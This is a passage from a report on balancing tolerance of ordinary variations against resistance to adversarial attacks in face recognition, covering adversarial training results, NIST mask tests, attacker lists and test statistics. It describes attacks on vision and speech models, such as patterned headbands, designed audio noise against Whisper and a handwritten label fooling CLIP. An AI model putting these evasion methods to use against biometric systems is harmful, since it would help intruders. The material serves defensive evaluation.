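With ε = 0 this is just σ². As ε grows, the model has more reason to keep ‖θ‖ small, even at some cost in ordinary error. How it can do so depends on how the rules limit the attacker:

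- An ℓ₁ limit restricts the sum of all the changes, and ‖θ‖ is then the largest single weight.
- An ℓ₂ limit restricts the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, and ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
- An ℓ∞ limit restricts the change to each feature separately, like the per-pixel limits above, and ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs.

If a core feature and a spurious one always agree, a model could put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each. Splitting the weight reduces ‖θ‖ from 1 to 0.5 under an ℓ₁ limit and to 0.71 under an ℓ₂ limit, because the attacker must divide a limited total change between two features. Under an ℓ∞ limit, ‖θ‖ stays at 1 because the attacker can change both features by the full amount. But if the spurious feature varies on a scale three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on it has the same effect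 as a weight of 1 on the core feature, so relying on it reduces ‖θ‖ even under an ℓ∞ limit. A wide, brightly colored headband might be such a feature.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained with ℓ₂ limits and ten with ℓ∞ limits. One test replaced each object's background with one from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random-class backgrounds shows how much a network relies on backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ₂ networks had a larger drop than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ₂ limit of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

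In another test, 95% of the training pictures showed land birds on land or waterbirds on water. The researchers kept each network's internal features fixed and trained only a new final layer. All ten ℓ₂ networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks on birds with the wrong background.

The damage was limited to some kinds of unusual pictures. On noisy or blurred pictures, the adversarially trained networks' accuracy fell roughly in proportion to their accuracy on clean pictures. They lost proportionally more on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that people took of objects in their own homes. ObjectNet varies viewpoint and rotation as well as background, so these results don't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

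A shortcut can make a network look more secure. The researchers tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red or green, usually according to class, and trained ordinary networks on them. The stronger the link between tint and class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same link. Similarly, a face system that partly identified people by their headbands might do well against faint pixel changes but accept a stranger wearing the right headband.

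### When adversarial training improves tolerance

Later work suggests that adversarial training does not always increase reliance on shortcuts. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a classifier with one core feature and one spurious feature. They varied how easily each feature separated the classes and how often the spurious feature matched the label in training. They then tested the classifier on data in which the spurious feature matched the label only half the time.

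Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change with the model at every step, so the researchers simplified it. They fitted a linear classifier to clean data, moved every training example a small distance in the direction that hurt this classifier most, and fitted a second classifier to the altered data.

Training on ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ changes could make the second classifier less accurate on the balanced test data if the spurious feature was easier to read than the core feature and nearly always agreed with the label. But training on ℓ∞ changes could improve accuracy if the spurious feature agreed with the label only moderately often, or if the core feature was easier to read. Experiments with artificial data, including some that used standard adversarial training with fresh attacks at each step, matched these predictions.

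This evidence is limited because the classifiers were linear, the main predictions assumed a very small change of 0.01, and the data had only two dimensions. But it offers a plausible reason why the ℓ∞ networks in Moayeri's tests gave mixed results. It also gives developers who use adversarial training another reason to vary the headbands in each person's pictures.

### Tolerance without a loss of ordinary accuracy

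A system can accept more variation without becoming less accurate on normal pictures, despite a common worry that it must. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) proved this in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. Their theorem concerns ordinary accuracy and does not cover security against pixel attacks. The paper's "adversary" can only choose the most misleading rotation and shift from a permitted range.

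The theorem sorts pictures into sets, each containing the versions of one picture that small rotations or shifts can produce. It assumes that:

- the correct label, or the probability of each label, is the same throughout each set;
- the developer can choose from a class of models that includes every model giving constant answers within each set;
- training finds the best model for the whole population of pictures, as if the data were unlimited.

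Under these conditions, a model with the lowest possible worst-case error also has the lowest possible ordinary error. If the natural data already include every version in each set, the reverse is also true (given a further technical condition on how the error is measured), and a model with the lowest possible ordinary error must give the same answer for every version in a set.

The proof requires each picture to belong to exactly one set. Small pixel changes do not divide pictures this way, because each picture has its own neighborhood of permitted changes, the neighborhoods overlap, and a chain of small steps can lead from one class to another. Headbands are an intermediate case. A wide one can hide what distinguishes two siblings, so the same picture could belong to either, and the first condition fails.

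Yang and colleagues tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They tried 775 combinations on each test picture and counted the picture as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every combination. Some of the training methods used the worst of ten random combinations for each training picture. The best methods also penalized the network for giving different outputs for the original and altered pictures.

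| Training | House numbers (SVHN): ordinary accuracy | House numbers: worst rotation and shift | CIFAR-10: ordinary accuracy | CIFAR-10: worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Worst of ten | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst of ten, with a penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |

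On house numbers, which appear at various angles in real photographs, the better methods improved both kinds of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered ordinary accuracy to nearly two points below standard training, so the theorem's result did not fully hold for a real network with limited data. In the second row, adding random variations to the training pictures left many combinations that still fooled the network. Similarly, a phone trained on randomly chosen headbands may recognize its user well in an average headband but still reject them in a particular one.

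### Using tolerance to make adversarial training stronger

Tolerance can also add a little security if the developer builds it into the attacks used in training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, built a classifier that averages its answers over several crops of each picture. During adversarial training, the simulated attacker had to find one set of pixel changes that worked across all the crops.

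Accuracy under attack was higher than with standard adversarial training, rising from 93.2% to 95.7% on MNIST and from 92.75% to 93.85% on a simplified version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the gain was about four points (the paper gives both 3.7 and 4.7). Accuracy on clean pictures also rose slightly.

Two comparisons help show where the gain came from. When the researchers attacked each crop separately during training, accuracy under attack on MNIST was 93.4%, about the same as the baseline. When they used the crops without adversarial training, accuracy under attack was only 0.5% on MNIST and 13.0% on CIFAR-10. Tolerance for cropping provided almost no protection on its own and helped only when the training attacks had to overcome it.

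Rotations of up to 4 degrees helped on CIFAR-10, but rotations of up to 30 degrees had little effect. The researchers suggest that larger rotations may need a larger network. The gains are small enough that differences in the test setup matter, and the paper reports the CIFAR-10 baseline as 49.7% in one place and about 47.4% in others.

### Training for both at once

The obvious solution is to train for tolerance and security together. Kamath and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on CIFAR-10. In the table below, "rotated" means a random rotation of up to 180 degrees, and "attacked" means a pixel attack limited to 8/255.

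| Training | Upright | Rotated | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Rotations only | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Attacks only | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Attacks first, then rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0% |
| Rotations first, then attacks | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Attacks on rotated pictures | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations first, then attacks on rotated pictures, both growing in steps | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

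Training in two stages failed because the second stage undid the first. A developer who makes a face network secure and later retrains it only on headband pictures could lose that security without noticing, unless someone repeats the attack tests. Training on both together worked better, and increasing the difficulty in steps worked better still. But the last network in the table was still about 8 points behind the attack specialist and 21 points behind the rotation specialist, and it misclassified a third of upright pictures.

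Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) found a smaller trade-off in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, probably in part because they limited the range of rotations and shifts. They also tested a combined attack that first chooses the worst rotation and shift and then alters the pixels. The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results. Every network in it except the ordinary one was trained with TRADES, a method that penalizes a network for changing its output when someone alters the picture.

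| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Worst rotation and shift | Pixel attack | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 25.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Rotations and shifts | 94.9% | 82.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pixel attacks | 84.9% | 18.5% | 53.0% | 3.5% |
| Both together | 82.8% | 68.0% | 39.8% | 19.4% |
| A random choice of all three | 83.7% | 76.0% | 49.5% | 35.3% |

The network in the last row was six points behind the specialist on rotations and less than four behind the specialist on pixel attacks. It did far better than either specialist when the attacker combined the two, and even resisted combined attacks better than the network trained only on them. In the first two rows, training on rotations and shifts alone improved both tolerance and ordinary accuracy but provided no security against pixel attacks, which adds to the evidence from Kamath's experiment.

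The third row matters most for testing. The network withstood 53% of pixel attacks on upright pictures, but only 3.5% when the attacker could also turn and shift the picture. An attacker in front of a phone can tilt their head and wear a patterned headband at the same time, so a phone could pass separate tests of tilted users and patterned headbands and still unlock for someone who combines the two.

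Rowe and colleagues also studied an artificial case similar to Kamath's, in which the attacker can swap the strong feature with some of the weak ones and then alter every feature slightly. They proved that no linear classifier does better than guessing under this combined attack, although one can get more than 99% of unaltered inputs right. The proof does not cover deeper networks, and the last row of the table suggests that they can do better.

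### Reducing the cost of combined training

Some of the performance lost in combined training may come from the training method itself. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train separate copies of a network, each on one task, instead of training one copy on everything. In the fullest version, one copy learns from ordinary pictures, another from ℓ∞ attacks and a third from ℓ₂ attacks. The method keeps a running average of the copies' weights and, after an initial period, regularly resets all the copies to this average. The final network is no larger than a normal one.

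On CIFAR-10, with a larger ResNet, this raised accuracy on clean pictures from 87.3% with standard adversarial training to 89.7%. Accuracy under a demanding set of attacks rose from 46.1% to 50.6% with the ℓ∞ limit and from 54.0% to 63.4% with the ℓ₂ limit. With a smaller ResNet, the three-copy version lost about a point of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but gained on the other two measures. The gains were also smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 improved by between one and two points on all three measures.

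These results show that a network can sometimes improve on several competing measures at once, so a loss under one training method may be avoidable with another. However, the copies specialized in clean pictures and pixel attacks, not in rotations or covered faces. A developer could add a copy that learns from headband pictures, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

### Models trained on very broad data

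Developers can also seek tolerance by training on an enormous variety of real examples, but this does not by itself provide security. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, and it coped well with background noise and unfamiliar recordings. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, added specially designed noise that was 35 to 45 decibels quieter than the speech, or less than a three-thousandth of its power. The noise ruined Whisper's transcripts and could even make it output a sentence that the attacker had chosen.

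Models trained on less varied data are also vulnerable to designed noise, so Whisper's tolerance may not have caused the weakness. The link between tolerance and vulnerability is more direct in CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found a unit in CLIP that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Such units help a model recognise the same thing in very different forms, but they also made CLIP easy to attack. When the researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

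That attack required only a pen and paper, with no calculation or access to the model. It worked because CLIP used written names as evidence of what an object was, though later models may handle such labels better.

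## Choosing which variations to accept and which attacks to resist

A handwritten label fools CLIP only if someone can put it in front of the camera, and it matters only if that person gains something by doing so. In the training experiments, the size of the conflict between tolerance and security also depended on which variations and attacks the researchers chose. The developer of a real product has to make the same choice, preferably before training, by listing the legitimate variations the system should accept and the attackers it should resist. A developer who writes these lists afterwards may be tempted to include whatever the finished system already handles.

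Security specialists in other fields already work this way. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Nicolas Papernot, then a researcher at Google Brain, argued that cryptography made no progress until researchers formally specified how attackers and defenders interact. After examining deployed systems with millions of users, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues similarly advised, in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), starting with who might want to abuse the system and what those people can do.

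### The list of variations

How far a developer should accommodate a variation depends on how often it occurs, which users it causes the system to reject, whether they can remove it, how much identifying information it hides, and how freely an attacker could control its appearance. The entries below are judgements about a phone sold to the general public, not measurements. A developer should replace them with data on the product's users.

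| Variation | How often | Who bears the rejections | Can the user remove it? | Identifying information hidden | Attacker's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headband | Now and then | Mostly people exercising or out in the cold | Yes, in a second | Little: forehead, part of the hairline | High: any printed pattern |
| Religious headwear | Daily for its wearers | Particular religious groups | Often not in public | Little for a turban or headscarf, most of the face for a veil | High: any printed pattern |
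| Bandage | Rarely, but for days or weeks | Injured people and patients | No | Depends on its place and size | Moderate: usually small, but printable |
| Glasses | Daily for many | People with poor eyesight | Yes, but they may not see the screen | Little with clear lenses, more with dark ones | High: frames can carry a pattern |
| Mask | Daily in some jobs and during epidemics | Health workers, people avoiding infection | Usually, sometimes at a risk | Much: nose, mouth and chin | High: a large printable surface |
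| Ageing | Everyone, slowly | People with old templates, especially the young | No | None hidden, but features change | Low |
| Poor light | Daily | Everyone, and more often people who work at night | Often, by moving | Anything from little to nearly all | Moderate: easy to dim, hard to pattern |

By these criteria, the case for making a special allowance for the headband is weak, because a rejection delays its wearer by only a few seconds. The headband leaves most of the face visible, so tolerating it need not reduce accuracy much, but an attacker could print anything on the fabric. A developer might reasonably accept ordinary headbands if doing so turns out to reduce accuracy and security only slightly, and otherwise have the user enter the passcode.

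A religious headscarf covers about the same area as a headband, or slightly more, and an attacker could print the same pattern on it. The security problem is nearly the same, but people who wear a headscarf for religious reasons have it on for almost every unlock outside the home and may be unwilling to remove it there. Suppose 1,000 people each unlock their phones 50 times a day. Twenty of them always wear a headscarf, and 200 wear a headband for one unlock a day. If the phone rejects a tenth of the attempts made in either, each headscarf wearer gets five rejections a day, and each headband wearer gets one every ten days. Together these make up 120 of the 50,000 daily attempts, or 0.24%. The phone could therefore stay well below NIST's recommended limit of 5% while rejecting each headscarf wearer five times a day.

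A passcode makes this less serious, but it is still unfair to a group that has to use it five times a day, because they have a phone that works less well for them. Biometric Update's *NIST finalizes first full digital identity guidelines update since 2017* reports that NIST's 2025 guidelines stress the importance of offering alternatives to face recognition.

The headscarf has one technical advantage, because someone who always wears one can enrol in it, and the system then has to tolerate only the differences between scarves. But if the network has learned to treat the scarf itself as evidence of identity, as Jacobsen's network did with the single added pixel, a stranger could borrow the scarf and be recognised as its owner.

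The two entries also affect each other. The network receives only pixels, not the wearer's reasons, so an attacker who fails with a patterned headband can try a patterned headscarf. If the phone accepts every headscarf, being strict about headbands adds little protection. The developer can still limit which appearances the phone accepts, for example to fabrics that people ordinarily wear. In the linear example, accepting ordinary headbands required much less tolerance than accepting every possible pattern, so the list should specify which of the two the developer means.

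### The list of attackers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, classifies them by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including the network's design and any defenses. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to submit inputs and observe the answers. *Gray-box* attackers fall in between. Assuming a white-box attacker is a strong assumption, but it lets a developer test the system against the worst case.

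The taxonomy's term "evasion attack" can cause confusion because Vassilev and colleagues use it for any attack that alters an input to change a trained model's answer. By that definition, a stranger who unlocks someone else's phone by wearing a patterned headband has carried out an evasion attack, but in face recognition this is called impersonation.

For a face system, the developer should also record how many tries the attacker gets and where the attacker's input enters the system. Four levels cover most cases:

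| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What the attacker may know | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stranger | Only whose face is in front of the camera | Nothing | A few before the phone asks for a passcode |
| Person with a designed object | Part of the scene, through a photograph, mask or printed headband | Anything from the user's appearance to the whole network | The same few |
| Person who injects digital images | Every pixel that the network receives | The same range | A few per account, perhaps on many accounts |
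| Person who queries the software directly | Every pixel, with an answer to each attempt | Little at first, more with each answer | Thousands, unless the owner limits them |

The false match rate covers only ordinary strangers. Someone who presents an object to the camera to defeat the system's policy is making a *presentation attack*, as international standards call it. Physical conditions make this harder than changing a digital picture. At the National Academies workshop, Bo Li of the University of Illinois listed obstacles including the camera's angle and distance, the lighting, and printers that reproduce colors imperfectly. Evtimov and colleagues noticed that the effect of physical adversarial objects also varied between video frames, coming close to the attacker's goal in some and disappearing in others.

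An attacker who injects images avoids all these obstacles. The risk is greatest in remote identity checks, where the picture may come from a device that the attacker owns. Checks designed for the camera may never run, according to Security Magazine. NIST's 2025 guidelines added controls against injection, and the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against those guidelines, has since added criteria for detecting it, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

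Refusing headbands would do little to stop an attacker who injects altered images, because that attacker can change the pixels of a bare forehead, or of the whole face, just as easily. The decision about which headbands to accept mainly concerns people who present objects to the camera. Training for headbands could still affect security against injected images, because Kamath's networks became easier to fool with small pixel changes after training on rotations. A developer who wants to resist injection would have to test whether training for headbands has the same effect.

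Limiting the number of tries helps most against attackers who query the system directly. An attacker who can see the similarity score can learn from each answer which changes raise it. Even an attacker who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" can search for the boundary between the two. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. A phone that allows five tries blocks such a search, but the attacker may be able to design the headband on a copy of the network, or on a substitute they trained themselves, and save the five tries for the finished headband. A photograph of the user gives them an approximate template to aim at.

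A limit on wrong inputs is still worth having. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system. They recommend that a system stop processing inputs after several wrong ones. Since perfect security is usually impossible, they aim to make attacks not worth carrying out.

A list of attackers should include people without technical expertise as well as experts with optimised patterns. Vassilev and colleagues recount that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, presented pictures or videos of others, or used deepfakes. In a later case, US prosecutors said that a man had used various wigs in a $2.5 million unemployment-benefit fraud. Wigs belong on both the list of attacks to resist and the list of variations to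 accept, since people also wear them after losing their hair to illness.

### How the purpose reverses the answer

Suppose the same network serves a phone and a police watchlist, which is a set of photographs of wanted people that a system compares with the faces of passers-by. The network can make the same two errors in both, but with different consequences:

| Error | Phone unlock | Watchlist search |
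|---|---|---|
| The right person, in a headband, scores below the threshold | The user has to type a passcode | A wanted person passes unnoticed |
| Someone else, in a headband, scores above it | An intruder gets in | The police may stop the wrong person |

On the phone, greater tolerance for headbands may help an impersonator. In the watchlist search, it improves security, because the attacker is usually someone on the list who wants to evade recognition. If the threshold is 0.70 and a plain headband lowers a wanted person's score from 0.80 to 0.60, the headband is an effective disguise. Retraining that raises the score to 0.75 allows the system to recognize the person despite the headband.

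That security covers only simple disguises. A wanted person could still wear a pattern designed to lower the score, and the training experiments give little reason to expect that training on ordinary variations would stop it. More tolerance may also produce more false matches, especially in a watchlist search, which compares each face with many photographs. A camera that compares 50,000 passers-by a day with 10,000 photographs makes 500 million comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, it would wrongly flag roughly 500 people a day, and doubling the rate would add about 500 more.

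Whether a covered face counts as an attack also depends on the system's purpose. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested software that detects presentation attacks and included ordinary protective face masks among the attacks. By definition, a presentation attack requires an intention to interfere with the system's policy. A nurse who unlocks a phone while wearing the same mask has no such intention, but software can't determine that from a picture of the mask. A detector that rejects every mask might therefore suit a casino looking for banned gamblers, but it would lock the nurse out of the phone.

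An identity-checking service has to guard against impersonation when it matches each applicant with a document. It may also search its records for one person applying under several names, and there it has to guard against evasion. It could use the same network for both tasks but would need separate lists of variations to accept and attacks to resist, and probably separate thresholds.

### The case for allowing some evasion

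This report has so far treated evading a watchlist as an attack. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that the people who evade surveillance include peaceful protesters as well as criminals, and that a face recognition system cannot determine whether a masked person is a protester or a bank robber. Making the system recognise people despite their masks stops both from evading it.

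In one hypothetical scenario, protesters cover their faces, and an authoritarian state responds with recognition that tolerates covered faces. The protesters then wear clothing and glasses with adversarial patterns, and the state makes its networks resistant to those patterns or switches to identifying people by their irises or their walk. Each technical step looks like an ordinary improvement in tolerance or security, but the protesters end up under closer surveillance than before. The techniques in this scenario come from published research.

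International human rights guidance gives the objection some support. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37*, on the right of peaceful assembly, notes that face coverings may protect privacy and counter reprisals, according to *HR Committee*, a summary by the free-expression organization ARTICLE 19. A United Nations explainer says that participants may wear face masks, with exceptions such as when their conduct gives reasonable grounds for arrest. The right to wear a mask protects participants much less if cameras can identify them despite the mask.

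Making every system easy to evade would be risky, because a mask that hides a peaceful protester could also hide someone wanted for murder, and a developer cannot build a network that fails only for the protester. Albert and colleagues therefore direct most of their proposals at how companies sell and support these systems. They suggest, for example, that vendors investigate how customers will use a system and refuse to help harden it against evasion where human rights are at risk. They concede that similar voluntary rules have had limited success in stopping abuses of commercial spyware.

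This argument also applies to phone developers. A network trained to recognise a phone's user in a headscarf or mask could become part of a surveillance system if the company sells it for that purpose. The list of accepted variations should therefore name the product it is for, and a new use should require a new list.

### Comparing the choices in pairs

In June 2019, US government agencies held a workshop on AI and cybersecurity with researchers from universities and industry. The workshop's technical report, published in June 2020 and included in Vanderbilt University's *Final Report* (2020), calls for "pairwise (or more) comparisons" of properties such as performance, security, robustness and fairness when people specify and verify AI systems. It gives no procedure for these comparisons and treats the trade-offs as a subject for research.

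Four properties make six pairs, and a developer who checks only one pair can miss a serious drawback. Suppose the phone refuses any face with a covered forehead. A developer who compared only performance with security would favor this rule, because it blocks printed headbands and hardly changes the average rejection rate. Comparing security with fairness would show that headscarf wearers can no longer use face unlock at all. Some problems appear only when testers examine more than two things together. For example, Rowe's network resisted pixel attacks on upright pictures but failed once the attacker could also tilt them.

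Comparisons can eliminate some designs without any agreement on how much each property matters. Take three designs with invented results:

| Design | Headscarf wearers wrongly rejected | Designed headbands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% |
| B | 3% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 20% |

B is a better choice than A because it rejects fewer users and is just as secure. Choosing between B and C is harder, since each is better on one measure. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting designs this way and use the term *Pareto front* for the set of designs that no other design improves on. They leave the choice among those designs to each organization because the acceptable level of risk depends on the use. Here the developer would have to estimate the harm each error does and decide whether accepting one more headscarf wearer in a hundred is worth accepting four times as many designed headbands.

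The participants in the 2019 workshop also complained that AI lacked the shared, precise definitions of an adversary that had helped other fields of security. But they warned that ignoring the practical limits on attackers can make a system look more vulnerable than it is. A useful entry therefore has to specify both the attacker and the attacker's limits. For the phone, the developer might write that it should accept its user in any headband or headscarf sold as ordinary clothing, and reject a stranger who has photographs of the user, a complete copy of the network, a good color printer and five tries. Injected images could have their own entry, with the phone's hardware as the main defense. For a watchlist camera, the entry could allow the same clothing, but the attacker would be a wanted person trying to lower their own score. That person may be able to walk past many cameras without ever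 learning which one recognized them.

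## Measuring how much the system accepts

After deciding that the phone should accept its user in any ordinary headband, a developer has to test whether it does and what else it now accepts. Testers usually start with ordinary people and calculate separate error rates for each variation on the list, because an overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a test compares pairs of strangers, and both people wear headbands in 1% of the comparisons. The system wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 of these but only 1 in 100,000 of the others. The overall false match rate is about 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the maximum NIST allows. Yet if the user enrolled in a headband, any stranger can raise their chance of being accepted to 1 in 1,000 by putting one on.

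### Who is wearing the headband

A headband test needs at least three kinds of comparison: no headband in either picture, a headband only in the new picture, and headbands in both pictures. Testers measure both error rates for each. The third kind is similar to what happens every day to a user who enrols in a headscarf. It can also reveal whether the network has learned to match headbands as well as faces, a fault that the other comparisons miss.

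For example, suppose an embedding has two equally long parts at right angles, one for the face and one for the headband. A picture without a headband has only the face part. The user's face and the stranger's face have nothing in common, so their face parts are also at right angles. The system scores two pictures by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

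| Template | New picture | User's score | Stranger's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bareheaded | Bareheaded | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Bareheaded | Headband | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Headband | The same headband | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Headband | An unrelated headband | 0.50 | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 0.45, the system always accepts the user but also accepts the stranger in a matching headband. At 0.60, it always rejects the stranger but also rejects a user who has changed headbands. A tester who put headbands only on the new pictures would see no danger from strangers at either threshold.

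If the network ignored headbands, the user would score 1 and the stranger 0 in every row. Both networks can tolerate a headband on a user who enrolled bareheaded, so only the comparisons with headbands in both pictures distinguish the two networks.

### Face masks as a large real example

The largest tests of this kind concern face masks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, NIST tested 89 algorithms submitted before mid-March 2020, using 6.2 million photographs from immigration applications and border crossings (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*). The researchers used software to draw a mask on only the new picture in each comparison, and set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 on uncovered faces. The best algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of uncovered users and about 5% of users in the largest masks, which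 hid about 70% of the face. Other algorithms that rejected fewer than 1% of uncovered users rejected 20% to 50% of masked ones.

Developers then had a few months to adapt. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 newer algorithms. The table shows the false non-match rates of four developers' algorithms from 2019 and from July or August 2020, tested with a wide mask that covers the nose to a typical height.

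| Developer | Uncovered, 2019 | Uncovered, 2020 | Masked, 2019 | Masked, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.1% | 0.5% | 64.7% | 5.4% |
| iQIYI | 1.3% | 0.9% | 28.7% | 4.5% |
| Moontime | 0.8% | 0.4% | 27.0% | 7.1% |
| Dahua | 0.4% | 0.3% | 17.8% | 6.6% |

All four also became slightly more accurate on uncovered faces, so tolerance for masks did not reduce their ordinary accuracy. However, their improvements were among the larger ones. The median false non-match rate on masked faces was only about 25% lower for the newer algorithms than for the older ones. NIST also did not know which developers had designed their algorithms to handle masks, so other changes may explain part of the gain.

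The results for strangers depended on which pictures showed a mask. With a mask only on the new picture, false match rates at a fixed threshold usually fell, though by less than half. After the July test, NIST concluded in a news release that masks did not undermine this aspect of security. When the researchers also masked the stored picture for the second report, most algorithms had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher at the same threshold. A threshold set for 1 false match in 100,000 would then allow between 1 in 10,000, which just meets NIST's limit, and 1 in 1,000. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* points out that a stranger would be far more likely to unlock a phone whose saved picture showed a masked person.

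Many algorithms also rejected fewer users when both pictures showed masks than when only one did. Similarly, in the headband example, everybody's scores are higher when both people wear the same thing.

Two algorithms, one from Idemia and one from Pensees, kept roughly the same false match rate regardless of who was masked. Deepglint's algorithm rejected the fewest masked users, at 2.4%, compared with 5.4% for Idemia's. An owner who looked only at rejections would choose Deepglint's over Idemia's, but Idemia's may be safer if users are likely to enrol while wearing masks.

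Ngan and colleagues describe one design that could avoid the problem. The software detects whether a face is masked and stores two sets of features, one from the whole face and one from the area around the eyes. It compares whole faces when neither face is masked and only the eye areas otherwise, so the mask has little effect on the comparison. A phone could handle headbands the same way by keeping a second template that leaves out the forehead.

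Matching masks may be only part of the explanation, because a network also has less evidence to tell two people apart when their noses and mouths are hidden. To help separate the two causes, a headband test should include pairs in identical headbands and pairs in different ones. If false matches rise only for identical headbands, the network is probably matching the pattern. If they rise for different headbands too, the network may be responding to any headband, or it may need the hidden forehead to tell people apart. NIST's researchers included both kinds of pair in their mask tests.

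NIST used digital masks in solid colors, so its results don't cover patterned fabric or how a dark mask can affect a camera's exposure. Smaller studies with real masks found broadly similar results for legitimate users. In *The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance* (2020), masks moved users' scores toward those of strangers in all three systems tested. *Masked Face Recognition* (2021) reports the same shift. Strangers' scores changed more when both people wore masks than when only one did, but still less than users' scores.

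An owner might respond to these rejections by setting a new threshold based on comparisons between uncovered and masked faces. *Real Masks and Spoof Faces* (2021) found that this made systems more vulnerable to presentation attacks, whether or not the attack included a mask.

### How many comparisons a test needs

NIST had enough photographs for 200 million comparisons between different people. A developer who photographs volunteers in real headbands will have far fewer comparisons, so a test with no false matches may have been too small to produce any.

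Suppose the true false match rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no false match in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A tester who sees no errors in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about three million. According to Biometric Update, 1 in a million is the default setting in NIST's one-to-one tests.

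These are minimum numbers. If one false match occurs, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the requirement, would produce at least one false match in about a quarter of tests with 30,000 trials. The tester also needs this many trials for every combination the developer wants to make a claim about. If only 300 of 30,000 comparisons have headbands in both pictures, the test can at best show that the false match rate for such comparisons is below about 1%.

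The same rule applies to wrongly rejected users. A developer can claim a false non-match rate below 5% if users wearing headbands make about 60 attempts without a rejection. A system with a true rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of passing this test, so a longer test that allows a few rejections would be fairer.

Testers can also easily overestimate how many independent trials a test contains. With 250 volunteers, a tester can form 31,125 different pairs, but each volunteer appears in 249 of them. One person whose face the network confuses with many others can therefore cause dozens of false matches, and a group without such a person can make the false match rate look too low. If each person could appear only once, the 250 volunteers would form 125 pairs, and a test with no false matches would only show that the rate is below 2.4%. The 31,125 overlapping pairs provide evidence somewhere between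 that of 125 and 31,125 independent pairs. A tester would need 60,000 people to form 30,000 fully independent pairs. Even NIST reused images, and Ngan and colleagues note that the lowest false match rate they could measure was therefore somewhat above 3/n.

If all the volunteers wear the same model of headband, the test covers only that model, however many people take part. Ten attempts by one user in one headband may likewise provide little more information than a single attempt. Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may not help a masked user, because the algorithm may consistently fail on that person's masked face.

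### The acceptance region as a volume

Ordinary strangers produce only ordinary inputs, no matter how many a tester recruits. Zhao and colleagues, whose single-feature toy example appeared earlier, wanted to know how a system treats every input it could receive. The systems they rebuilt use a separate classifier for each user. Each classifier receives a list of features, such as a face embedding.

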